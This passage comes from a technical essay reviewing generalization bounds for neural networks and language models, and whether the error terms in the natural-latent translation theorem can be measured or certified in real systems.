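One can also split the training data, use one part to choose the prior and calculate the bound on the other part. The prior then sits close to the final network, so the complexity term is small. In the 2022 paper, this made an enormous difference:

| Data | Bound with a prior fixed in advance | Bound with a prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
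| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

But the method turns into an ordinary held-out test as the prior improves. Suppose the prior is trained on half of 60,000 images, and training on the other half doesn't change the network. The complexity term is then zero, and the second half serves as a test set. If the network misclassifies 1% of those images, the PAC-Bayes formula guarantees an error of at most 1.3%, while a standard test-set calculation guarantees at most 1.1%.

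Such a bound no longer measures what the network learned from the first half. The network could have stored all of those images, and the complexity term would still be zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore used priors fixed in advance when they wanted to explain generalization.

A prior can also be informative without using any of the task's data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers bounds for prompts that an optimizer chooses for a fixed language model. If all prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 are equally likely, each has a negative log probability of 216 nats, and with 1,000 examples the bound allows a gap of 33 percentage points. Under a prior that favours fluent sentences, a fluent prompt might have only 2 nats per token, which would reduce the allowed gap to 15 points.

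### The first bounds for language models

A language model's usual loss is the number of bits it needs to encode the next token, −log2 p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. This loss has no maximum, since p can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the standard bounds require a maximum. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues solved this by mixing each prediction with a small share of random guessing, so that no token has a probability near zero.

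They counted each document as one example because tokens in the same document are not independent. Their training data, OpenWebText, has 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents. To make the description of a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights short enough, they combined the random-matrix method with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which builds the change to each large weight matrix from two much smaller ones.

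The bound for the compressed model was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The bound on the share of tokens where its top prediction is wrong was 96.4%. The same method gave a bound of 70.76 bits per token for an ordinary GPT-2, which is far worse than guessing. The compressed model was not a usable language model, because its text was ungrammatical and consisted mostly of common words and punctuation.

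### Counting tokens instead of documents

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as a data point. For each position in the training text, they compare the model's loss on the actual next token with its expected loss if that token were redrawn given the same preceding text. For a fixed model, these differences have an expected value of zero whatever text came before, and Azuma's inequality bounds their sum much as Hoeffding's does for independent examples.

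With over a thousand times as many examples, a much longer description is affordable. It was enough to take existing models and quantize them, which means rounding each weight to one of a few values. The resulting GPT-2 writes coherent text. The LLaMA models come from Meta, and their bounds use Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Model | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing | Bound on wrong top predictions |
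|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, counting documents | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, counting tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights, counting tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, 2 bits each | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, 2 bits each | 6.14 | 14.97 | 56.2% |

To check that the GPT-2 bound reflects more than simple word statistics, the researchers calculated bounds for models that only count which tokens follow which. The best of these used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. Using four previous tokens raised the bound to 22.4 bits because the table of counts became so large. GPT-2 restricted to four previous tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits.

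The guarantee covers new next tokens but not new contexts. Suppose a training document contains "The committee met on Tuesday to discuss the". The theorem limits the model's expected loss on newly drawn, plausible next words, averaged over this and every other context in the training text. It does not limit the loss on a sentence from a different document.

This still rules out the crudest form of memorization. A model that had only stored the training text would confidently predict the original word and do badly when the redrawn word was different. Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to estimate how varied the possible next words are, and found substantial variety even deep into a document. But the theorem cannot distinguish memorization from understanding where the context almost determines the next word, as in the middle of a famous quotation.

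Some applications need this kind of guarantee. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and use a model to choose which amino acid to change, so the contexts are already in the model's training data. For a model of antibody sequences with 94 million weights, the bound was 1.62 bits per amino acid, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

For ordinary text, a held-out test gives a tighter result that also applies more broadly. If one takes a single token from each of 10,000 new documents, the measured share of wrong top predictions is within 1.2 percentage points of the true share, with 95% confidence, and the result applies to new contexts. Developers often train language models on each document only once. Training then already provides a similar test, because the loss on each new batch, measured before the model learns from it, is a loss on unseen text.

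Another approach counts the features a model uses instead of its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds GPT-2's loss at 14.84 bits, just below the loss from random guessing. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, and random guessing gives a loss of 17.97. The measured losses were 7.37 bits for GPT-2 and 6.43 for Gemma-2B. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

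### Why larger models can have better bounds

In the table, larger models have worse bounds. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 billion bits to describe, or 0.12 bits for each token in Amber. This adds about 20 percentage points to the bound on wrong top predictions, compared with about 6 for the model with 7 billion weights. The larger model makes fewer mistakes, but the improvement is too small to offset the larger addition.

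However, developers usually train larger models on more data. For a given computing budget, the best results come from about 20 training tokens per weight. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, studied bounds under this rule. Larger models then have longer descriptions but proportionally more data, so the complexity per token, C, stays the same.

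They also replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes account of how much the loss varies. Averages of quantities that vary little settle down faster. The largest term in the bound is therefore proportional to C instead of its square root, which helps because C is well below 1. With 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C is about 1/9, and the gap is at most the sum of four terms:

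| Source | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Complexity, C × ln(50,000) | 1.2 |
| Mixing in random guesses, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| Rounding the weights | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 |

For a typical training loss of 2 nats, the bound is about 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for random guessing. On the Pythia models, a family whose training data and intermediate versions are public, the bound fell steadily as the models grew. Most of the gap between the bound and the training loss did not shrink, because its two largest terms depend on C, which stays constant. The improvement came from the training loss and the two small terms.

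Finzi and colleagues also give an argument that C itself should fall. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each token using the current model, and both then train on it. At the end the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the length of the text when encoded with the finished model gives an estimate of the information in the model.

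For the Pythia models, this estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights contains only about 10 times as much information. Counting the bits in the weights still gave better bounds at the sizes tested, but the trend suggests that the new estimate would give better ones somewhere above 20 billion weights. The estimate is not fully rigorous, because the finished model might not be the most efficient way to encode the text.

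### Guarantees for the original network

The guarantees so far apply to noisy or compressed networks. *Bound to Disagree* transfers them to the original network by using a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. The original can only be wrong where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree. If the surrogate is wrong at most 8% of the time and the two disagree on 3% of inputs, the original is wrong at most 11% of the time, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

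Measuring disagreement requires extra data, but the data can be unlabelled, so the method is useful when examples are easy to collect and correct answers are hard to obtain. If the extra data were labelled, one could test the original network on it directly.

One type of surrogate depends on only a small part of the training data. The remaining examples then work almost like a test set, except that the bound must include a penalty for choosing which examples to use. If 100 out of 60,000 images determine the surrogate, its error on new images can exceed its error on the remaining images by at most about 8 percentage points. *Bound to Disagree* applies the method to models including an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 model that classifies product reviews.

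*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) claims a guarantee that needs neither a surrogate nor any change to the network. The method divides the space of images into 200 regions and adds to the training error a penalty based on how many training images fall in each region. The results cover 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million weights. For ConvNeXt Large, the training error is 3.8%, the test error is 15.6%, and the bound is 40.5% with randomly placed regions and 30.3% with regions based on separate images.

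This claim cannot be right as stated. The penalty depends on the images but not on the network or the labels. With random regions, it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with random labels. Its training error was 4.8%, so the formula would guarantee a test error below 42%, but its actual test error was 99.9%.

The proof of Than and Phan's guarantees seems to go wrong at a step that treats the trained network as fixed while averaging over the data that produced it. This step fails most clearly for a network that has memorized its training examples. *Bound to Disagree* describes the guarantees as vacuous, but a vacuous bound is still true, and these seem to be false.

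### Fine-tuning with checkable rewards

Bounds have also become much tighter for fine-tuning, because only the change to an existing model needs to be described. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studied training in which a program checks each answer, for example by running code the model wrote. It used Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights.

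An ordinary LoRA adapter is far too large. In *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a blog post about the work, they estimate that even the smallest standard one is more than 500 times over the budget. They therefore trained in three stages:

1. A teacher learns the task with a large adapter. Its size doesn't matter, because the bound covers only the final model.
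2. A student with 3,984 adjustable numbers learns to imitate the teacher. The teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas the original reward arrives only once per answer.
3. Each of the 3,984 numbers is rounded to one of five values.

The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training it on the rewards without a teacher lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 percentage points on average.

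Language models choose their words partly at random, which adds a second source of uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues handle this by treating the random draws as an extra input, fixed separately from the model, and averaging over 64 answers per prompt. They also estimate the student's accuracy on 4,096 of the training prompts instead of all of them. Their formula then gives these deductions from the measured accuracy:

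| Task | Training prompts | Description of the change | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

Even after these deductions, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy. The largest gain was on database queries, where the base model got about 5% right and the student was guaranteed to get about 56% right. Part of that gain may come from learning the required format, since a correct query in the wrong format earned no credit.

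Holding back the same 4,096 prompts as a test set would have been simpler. The deduction would be 1.9 points for any model, including the more accurate teacher, whereas the bound deducts 2.2 points just for estimating the training accuracy from that many prompts. For tasks outside the training distribution, Zhu and colleagues use a fresh set of labelled examples and the compression term disappears, so the method is effectively a held-out test.

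The proof also assumes that the base model is independent of the training prompts. Many of the mathematics problems had been public since 2024, so Qwen's developers may have trained on some of them. A test set of problems from the same collection would have the same weakness.

### Whether the measures rank models correctly

A bound can be far too high and still be useful for comparing models, if it is lower for the ones that generalize better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020). They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers with different depths, widths, learning rates and other settings, until all fitted the training data about equally well. They then checked how well each of more than 40 complexity measures predicted which networks generalized better.

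Many measures based on the size of the weights ranked the networks worse than chance. The most successful measures were based on how much random or worst-case changes to the weights increase the training error. These come from PAC-Bayes theory, where a network that tolerates such changes can be described with less precision.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) changed one setting at a time and checked whether each measure moved in the same direction as the generalization gap. Some measures did well on average, but for every measure there was at least one type of change where it always moved in the opposite direction from the gap. A developer who used one of these measures to choose a network's width, for example, could therefore be wrong every time.

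The later bounds for language models can also rank models wrongly. In the token-level results, the bounds for three sizes of GPT-2 are 7.61, 8.50 and 10.47 bits, so the smallest model has the best bound. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the same models score 46%, 55% and 60%. Lotfi and colleagues report correlations of about 98% and 99% with performance on other tasks, but they calculated these across four model sizes from the expected loss that the theorem bounds, not from the bound itself.

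Than and Phan report a 98.6% correlation between test error and a measure of how a network's mistakes are distributed across regions. But they compute that measure from the network's mistakes on the same validation images used for the published test errors. For the six networks they list, the measure is 10 to 12 times the test error, so it is roughly proportional to the test error.

### Whether the bounds explain generalization

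A held-out test usually gives a tighter bound, so the main reason to want these bounds is that they might explain why networks generalize. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of several of the compression papers, makes this case in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He argues that a model flexible enough to fit anything can still generalize if it has a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for simple solutions that fit the data. For example, a high-degree polynomial can fit a few points and still generalize if large coefficients on the high powers carry a penalty. On this view, counting weights was the wrong way to measure complexity, and compression bounds correct that mistake.

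Two experiments support the compression argument. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, so that the model could no longer learn from word order, their bound on how often the model's top prediction is wrong became vacuous. In the later token-level paper, they trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some produced by short formulas and some random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models forgot the random sequences much faster than the patterned ones. Models therefore seem to need more bits for memorized facts than for rules.

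A held-out test shows that a particular model works on new data. A compression bound also shows that the model's training error and description length are enough to account for this, because any model with the same training error and description length would very probably work as well.

But these bounds explain only part of how well the networks perform. The 2019 bound for ImageNet guarantees only that the compressed network does slightly better than guessing, while the network actually got about two thirds of the images right. The description length therefore accounts for only the first few percentage points of that accuracy. The bounds for fine-tuning leave much less unexplained, but they start from a base model that already has most of the relevant skills, and they do not explain how it acquired them.

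A deeper objection is that the bounds do not explain why trained networks are compressible. A model that fits the data and has a short description generalizes, but this leaves open why gradient descent finds such a model among all those that fit. A network may also compress well because it has learned a real pattern, in which case its short description is a result of good learning rather than the cause.

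Gastpar and colleagues' impossibility results imply that a tight bound has to rely on some fact about the data or the algorithm. Compression bounds rely on the fact that networks trained on real images and text have short descriptions, which has so far been observed but not proved. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, where they can estimate a model's complexity from how its loss falls during training but do not know why the loss falls that way.

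## Whether the errors can be measured in real systems

Anyone with a trained network can calculate a generalization bound from its training error and description length. A translation bound requires estimating, from data, the redundancy errors of Alice's latent and the mediation error of Bob's. Redundancy errors are fairly easy to bound, but mediation errors are much harder. For observables as detailed as photographs or long texts, no realistic amount of data is enough to bound them without further assumptions.

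### Redundancy errors

One can estimate an upper limit on H(Λ|X1) by training a predictor of Λ from X1 on some samples and measuring its average loss on others. If the predictor assigns probability q to the latent's true value, its loss is −log2 q bits. Its expected loss is H(Λ|X1) plus the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones, which is never negative.

Suppose Alice's latent is whether a photograph shows a dog, and X1 is the left half of the photograph. A classifier that sees only this half always gives its guess a probability of 99.5%, and it gets 50 of 10,000 new photographs wrong. Its average loss is 0.045 bits.

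The average loss on the sample could be lower than the true average by chance, so the limit also needs a statistical margin. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) uses a standard margin, the largest possible loss times √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) for N samples and a chance of failure δ. The largest possible loss here is log2 200, or 7.6 bits. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.10 bits, so H(Λ|X1) is at most 0.15 bits.

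Counting mistakes gives a better limit here. With 50 mistakes in 10,000, the true error rate is at most 0.63% with 95% confidence, and Fano's inequality then limits the redundancy error to 0.055 bits. If the right half does equally well and Bob's latent mediates exactly, at most 0.11 bits of uncertainty about the dog remain given Bob's latent. Even with no mistakes on 10,000 photographs, the true error rate could still be 0.03%, so the redundancy error would only be guaranteed to be below 0.004 bits.

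These are upper limits, so a poor classifier makes a concept look less redundant than it is. The method also needs samples of the latent itself. For a person's concept, that means asking the person to label photographs, and any inconsistency in the labels adds to the error.

For a stochastic latent, the redundancy error excludes the noise that remains once both observables are known. This adds no difficulty if the latent comes with a rule that gives its probabilities for each combination of observables, because one can use the rule to calculate the noise for each sample and then take the average.

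### Why samples cannot certify mediation

The mediation error is also a difference between two entropies:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1|Λ) − H(X1|X2,Λ)

A predictor of X1 from Λ gives an upper bound on the first term. The second term needs a lower bound, which no predictor can provide. If a model needs 3,000 bits on average to encode a text given X2 and Λ, the conditional entropy is at most 3,000 bits, but a better model might need only 2,000.

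McAllester and Stratos proved that this problem affects every method. Consider any procedure that takes N samples and reports a lower limit on an entropy, and suppose the limit is correct with 99% confidence whatever the distribution. The reported limit will almost never exceed about 2 ln N + 5 nats:

| Samples | Highest entropy that anyone can certify |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 34 bits |
| 1 million | 47 bits |
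| 1 billion | 67 bits |
| 1 trillion | 87 bits |

The proof compares two sources that produce nearly identical samples. Suppose one source is a camera that takes a new photograph every time, and the other picks at random from a stock of five billion photographs the camera took earlier. In 99% of cases, 10,000 pictures from the stock include no repeats, so they look like 10,000 new ones. But the stock has an entropy of at most log2 of five billion, or 32 bits. A procedure that is right about the stock therefore can't report more than 32 bits for the camera, even if the camera's true entropy is millions of bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a similar limit in terms of sample size, which has to grow exponentially with the mutual information one wants to certify.

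A lower limit on the entropy of data is a claim that no model will ever predict the data better than that limit allows. McAllester and Stratos remark that such limits amount to proofs that superintelligence does not exist, so it is unsurprising that we cannot establish them.

Suppose two texts of 1,000 tokens each are independent given a small latent, so the true mediation error is zero. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits code lengths of 2.2 to 3.3 nats per token, depending on the language model and the type of text. At 2.4 nats per token, each text takes about 3,460 bits. Even with a trillion pairs, nobody can certify more than about 87 bits for the second term, so the best guarantee is a mediation error below about 3,400 bits. Closing the gap would take more than 2^1,700 pairs. For two photographs that the best available model compresses to 100,000 bits each, the best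 guarantee would be an error below about 99,900 bits.

A better formula would not help. Suppose the second text is an encrypted copy of the first. The two texts share all their information but look unrelated to anyone without the key. A procedure that certified a small mediation error for unrelated texts would therefore wrongly certify one for the encrypted pair too.

Changing the measure of error doesn't help either. Lorell (2025) points out in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much a sample reveals about which of two distributions it came from. If a classifier couldn't tell real pairs from independent ones, that would suggest a small error, but another classifier might tell them apart.

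### What people can measure instead

The problem disappears when the observables have few possible values. In the original flower field, each species has only 25 combinations of height and colour, so 10,000 plants are enough to count how often each occurs. The true mediation error is zero, and an estimate from the counts would typically be about 0.002 bits.

One can replace detailed observables with short summaries, such as one of ten labels for each half of a photograph. The translation theorem applies to any two variables, so it still holds if the summaries determine Alice's concept. Bob's latent must also have few possible values for the counting to work. But anyone with samples of both latents can skip the theorem, train a model to predict Alice's latent from Bob's, and measure its loss. The theorem is more useful when nobody has located Bob's latent, but then nobody can measure that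 latent's mediation error.

For detailed observables, one can estimate mutual information without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos train one model to predict X1 without seeing X2 and another to predict X1 from X2, then subtract the second model's loss from the first's. They tested this on pairs of 128-number vectors that shared 106 nats of information. Their method estimated 104 nats, while the best of six alternatives estimated 62. Their method also estimated 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations.

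The same method can estimate a mediation error if both models also receive the latent. But the estimate can be too high or too low, because each loss may exceed the entropy it estimates. When McAllester and Stratos shuffled the articles and translations to make the pairs unrelated, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Errors that large exceed the entropy of a yes-or-no concept.

If the 120-bit estimate is right, a latent also needs about 120 bits of entropy or more to mediate well between the two articles, because a latent with h bits of entropy can lower the dependence between two observables by at most h bits. A yes-or-no label would leave at least 119 bits of dependence.

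Comparing two latents is easier than measuring either one's mediation error. If a latent is a function of the two observables, then

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) + H(Λ) − I(X1;Λ) − I(X2;Λ)

The first term on the right is hard to measure, but it is the same for every latent. The others are easy to estimate for a latent with few values. For example, if a topic label has 5 bits of entropy and can be determined from either article alone, it lowers the mediation error by exactly 5 bits, whatever the error was before. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a search method based on a similar relation. Among latents with a given entropy, the one with the largest sum of mutual information with each observable has both the smallest mediation error and the smallest total redundancy error. The post does not test the method on data.

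### When the distribution is the model's own

The second term can be measured when a language model writes the text, because the model assigns a probability to every text it writes. Suppose someone gives a model a verdict on a film, good or bad, and the model writes two reviews in a row. The verdict is the latent. The model's token probabilities give the exact loss on the second review given the verdict and the first review, and the average of this loss equals the entropy.

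If that average is 500 bits, and a predictor that sees only the verdict has an average loss of 530 bits, the mediation error is at most 30 bits plus a statistical margin. The predictor can be the same model with the first review removed from its input. If the difference between the two losses typically varies by 5 bits between pairs, 10,000 pairs give a margin of about 0.1 bits. A similar calculation works for a latent computed from the finished reviews, but it also requires a predictor that estimates the latent from one review.

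In some models, mediation holds by design. A standard variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, first draws a list of numbers and then draws each pixel independently given that list. The list therefore mediates perfectly between the two halves of any generated image. If a classifier recognises a dog from either half with a redundancy error of at most 0.055 bits, then by the theorem the list determines whether there is a dog to within 0.11 bits.

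These results apply to the images or texts that the model generates, which may differ from real ones. Two real reviews may be related in ways that the model has not learned, and the measurement would miss this. One could try to show that the model's distribution is close to the true one by bounding the KL divergence between them, but this divergence is the model's loss on real data minus the entropy of that data, so certifying that it is small would again require a lower bound on an entropy.

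Samples therefore also can't certify that both agents assign the same probabilities to the observables, which is premise 1 of the translation argument. As with the million-bit strings, errors that are small under the AI system's distribution may not be small under the person's.

### Whether a better latent exists

Measuring the errors of one latent does not show whether a better one exists. Wentworth and Lorell meant their resampled latent to settle this. It is built by drawing a new value for each observable, conditional on all the others. Suppose there are three batches of 500 rolls of the same die, whose bias is unknown. To resample the first batch, one estimates the bias from the other two and simulates 500 new rolls. The new rolls still reflect the bias, but not the chance details of the original batch.

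In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved that the resampled latent is "competitively optimal", meaning that no latent can have errors smaller by more than a certain factor. If some latent over three observables has a mediation error of m and stochastic redundancy errors of at most r, the resampled latent's redundancy errors are at most 9m + 7r. The resampled latent's mediation error between one observable and the rest is no larger than its redundancy error. So if the resampled latent has a redundancy error of 1.6 bits, no latent can have all its errors below 0.1 bits.

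The later counterexample to *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* does not affect this theorem. The failed lemma redraws a latent from one observable, whereas the 2024 theorem redraws the observables, and its proof does not use the lemma. The chain rule also gives a direct proof, with a smaller factor for three observables. For n observables, it runs as follows:

1. The fresh values are drawn independently of one another given the original observables. The resampled latent's redundancy error given X1 is therefore at most the sum, over the fresh values, of what each one shares with the other observables given X1.
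2. The fresh value of any observable except X1 shares exactly as much as the original value shared with the remaining observables given X1. This is at most m + r.
3. The fresh value of X1 shares at most 3(m + r), by a few more steps of the same kind.
4. The total is (n + 2)(m + r), or 5(m + r) for three observables.

The factor has to grow with n, as the even-number example shows. With 24 bits, a constant latent has a total error of 1 bit, but resampling reproduces every bit, so the resampled latent is the whole record. Knowing one bit of that record leaves 22 bits unknown, while the formula 9m + 7r allows only 9.

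This matters for the one numerical test that Wentworth and Lorell published with the theorem, on the 24 noisy readings of a single number. They assumed normal distributions, for which every error has an exact formula. The resampled latent had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, slightly below the 2.139 bits for the number itself. They applied the factors 9 and 7 to this result, but those factors do not hold for 24 observables in general. With a factor of 26, the test rules out only latents whose mediation and redundancy errors total less than 0.08 bits, so a latent could have far smaller errors than either of the two they tried and still be compatible with the theorem.

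### Searches in data and trained networks

When Wentworth and Lorell announced their proof about deterministic latents in August 2025, they also proposed a search that doesn't require constructing a latent. It looks through a dataset for three variables such that any two are independent given the third. Any one of the three is then a stochastic natural latent over the other two, because the three independence conditions are the mediation condition and the two redundancy conditions. The final step would be to work out the deterministic label that the three share.

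The search is practical for variables with few values. A dataset with 1,000 yes-or-no variables contains 166 million triples. With 10,000 samples, chance adds only about 0.0001 bits to each estimated error when the true error is zero. Three unrelated variables also pass the test, so the search must be limited to triples whose variables share information.

A successful search would currently prove little by itself. Suppose three sensors record the same fair coin flip, and each is independently wrong 1% of the time. Given any one sensor, the other two share 0.041 bits of information, so the total stochastic error is 0.12 bits. With the constant of 96 reported under *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, the bound guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 11.7 bits, which is vacuous for one coin flip. But the first sensor's reading is itself a deterministic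 latent with a total error of only 0.14 bits, and one can measure that error directly.

No one appears to have published results from such a search, or the mediation and redundancy errors of a concept inside a trained network. The numerical tests have used distributions that researchers specified themselves, such as coin flips, bell curves and pairs of noisy bits. Wentworth and Lorell cite indirect evidence that different networks learn similar concepts, including the success of merging separately trained models. This evidence supports convergence in general, but it doesn't show whether the remaining uncertainty about a typical concept is 0.01 bits or 0.9 bits.

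The lack of real examples is a common complaint about the theory. One commenter on *The Plan 2025 Update*, a yearly report on the research programme, objected that the work had improved the understanding of some toy cases but left most of what matters about concepts unstudied. Another argued that it had jumped from a few examples to a general theory and had lumped together very different things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree".

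Some neighbouring work does compare what networks learn with known concepts. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) searched for high-level factors in a small network trained on a divisibility task, without specifying which concepts to look for. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with a known concept. Two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32 on a related measure, compared with at most 0.14 for controls.

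The study did not test mediation or redundancy, and even its best correlation would leave a large error in bits. Two fair yes-or-no variables with a correlation of 0.80 disagree 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about one given the other. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the network may solve the task with a different strategy, such as a heuristic that works only for numbers up to a million.

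## What a loose bound can support

Premise 4 of the translation argument, that C × ε is small enough, remains unchecked for real systems because the errors for concepts in trained networks haven't been measured. But bounds also have uses besides guaranteeing a particular limit on error, and some of these depend much less on the size of C.

### Promising a particular error

The most direct use of the translation theorem has three steps:

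1. Alice's two redundancy errors and Bob's mediation error add up to at most E bits.
2. By the theorem, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most E bits of uncertainty left about Alice's.
3. E bits is small compared with the information in Alice's latent, and small enough for the task.

With two observables, the factor on the total error is 1, so the constant doesn't loosen the bound. If E is 0.1 bits and Alice's latent is a yes-or-no concept, the best guess of its value is wrong at most 5% of the time. Step 1 is the weak point, because mediation errors are hard to certify for observables as detailed as photographs.

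Entropy also ignores how hard something is to compute, and a smaller E would not fix that. A 2023 critique of Wentworth's research programme gives the example of a one-way permutation, a way of scrambling a string that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent is a scrambled version of Alice's, the conditional entropy is exactly zero and the guarantee is perfect, but translating Bob's latent back into Alice's is practically impossible. Wentworth accepted this criticism and replied that his main focus had become how concepts are encoded. The critics thought the theorems might carry over to a version of information theory that accounts for limits on computing power, but possibly only after major changes.

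### Showing that the errors vanish together

Any finite constant factor, whether 3 or 1771, is enough to support the more modest claim that the error in the translation shrinks to zero as the errors in the conditions do. The exact theorem is then relevant to systems that only nearly meet its conditions. The claim is not trivial, because it fails for the theorem about lines and parabolas and for two agents whose predictions are only close in KL divergence.

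In some systems, a large constant just means more data is needed. Carol's redundancy error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of flips. If the constant were 1,000 times larger, she would need a million times as many flips for the same guarantee, but some number of flips would always be enough.

Other systems never get close to the ideal case. More flips do not reduce the total stochastic error of a coin's exact bias, and better thermometers do not bring their errors closer to zero. The claim is still true of these systems, but it has no consequences because ε does not shrink.

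The 2023 critique makes a related objection to theorems about limits. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out that information before it reaches another galaxy. A theorem about the information that survives to infinite distance therefore misses most of the concepts people use. The later theorems on natural latents partly answer this objection because they hold at every finite error. But a proof of continuity cannot establish how large the error is for the gear at a few feet, so someone still has to find that out.

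### Showing what a guarantee requires

The theorem also holds in the "only if" direction. A guarantee that covers every mediating latent requires Alice's latent Λ' to be redundant, because Bob may use X1 or X2 itself as his latent. The approximate version has no constant in its bound. If the guarantee leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Λ', then H(Λ'|X1) and H(Λ'|X2) are each at most δ. For latents that contain noise, *minimal motivation of natural latents* concludes that the natural latent conditions are again both necessary and sufficient.

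If Bob's latent mediates perfectly, the two halves of the theorem together show that the best guarantee covering every such latent lies between the larger of Alice's two redundancy errors and their sum, a range of at most a factor of two. For example, if each half of a photograph leaves 0.05 bits of uncertainty about whether it shows a dog, the best guarantee is between 0.05 and 0.1 bits.

The condition is most useful for showing that no good guarantee exists. Suppose half of all contracts contain a harmful clause, which is equally likely to be in the first or second half, and nothing else in the contract hints at it. Someone who reads only one half is left with an average of 0.69 bits of uncertainty about whether the contract is harmful. If the two halves are the observables, no guarantee that covers every mediating latent can be better than 0.69 bits.

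The translation may still succeed without a guarantee. A contract reviewer that recorded the first half of every contract and ignored the second would be unusual, and a system trained to find harmful clauses would probably represent them somewhere. Wentworth and Lorell describe their conditions as the most general ones "absent further constraints" on the other agent. They also expect that systems with limited internal bandwidth will often represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, but nobody has yet turned this expectation into a theorem. A guarantee about harmful clauses would need an assumption of this kind about what the other system stores.

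### Ruling things out

The theorem also implies that if Bob's latent leaves D bits of uncertainty about Alice's, the two redundancy errors and the mediation error add up to at least D bits.

Suppose an AI system has a category that leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about whether a plant is a tulip, while height and colour each leave only 0.05 bits. The category's mediation error must then be at least 0.4 bits. If the system predicts colour from height as well as possible, it must be using something besides that category, so a researcher knows to keep looking for it.

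A large constant weakens this use exactly as much as it weakens a guarantee. Under weak redundancy with 1,000 observables, the same 0.5 bits would show only that the mediation and redundancy errors are not both below 0.00025 bits. The theorem on deterministic latents has the same problem. If the best deterministic latent for two observables has a total error of 1 bit, a constant of 96 implies that every stochastic latent has a total error of at least 0.01 bits. With a constant of 1771, that minimum falls to 0.0006 bits. Few people would hope for errors that small in real data, so these results exclude almost nothing of interest.

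D is also hard to establish, since a better classifier might detect the concept that an earlier one missed in an AI system's internal activity.

### Deciding what to measure

A bound with several terms can also help identify what might go wrong. Each term is an error to try to reduce, so it makes sense to start with the largest. A constant that multiplies every option equally doesn't affect the choice. Wentworth and Lorell's advice to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two halves comes from this kind of reasoning. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* similarly suggests avoiding a factor of n by using only a few variables at a time, which should be fine "for many and arguably most use cases".

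Reducing a bound does not necessarily reduce the error. Splitting the 2,001 coin flips into two halves made the bound far smaller, but the true value stayed the same because nothing about the coin or either latent had changed. Bounds can also rank options wrongly, as the generalization bounds for three sizes of GPT-2 did. They are useful for suggesting where a translation might fail, but people should test the translation directly when they can.

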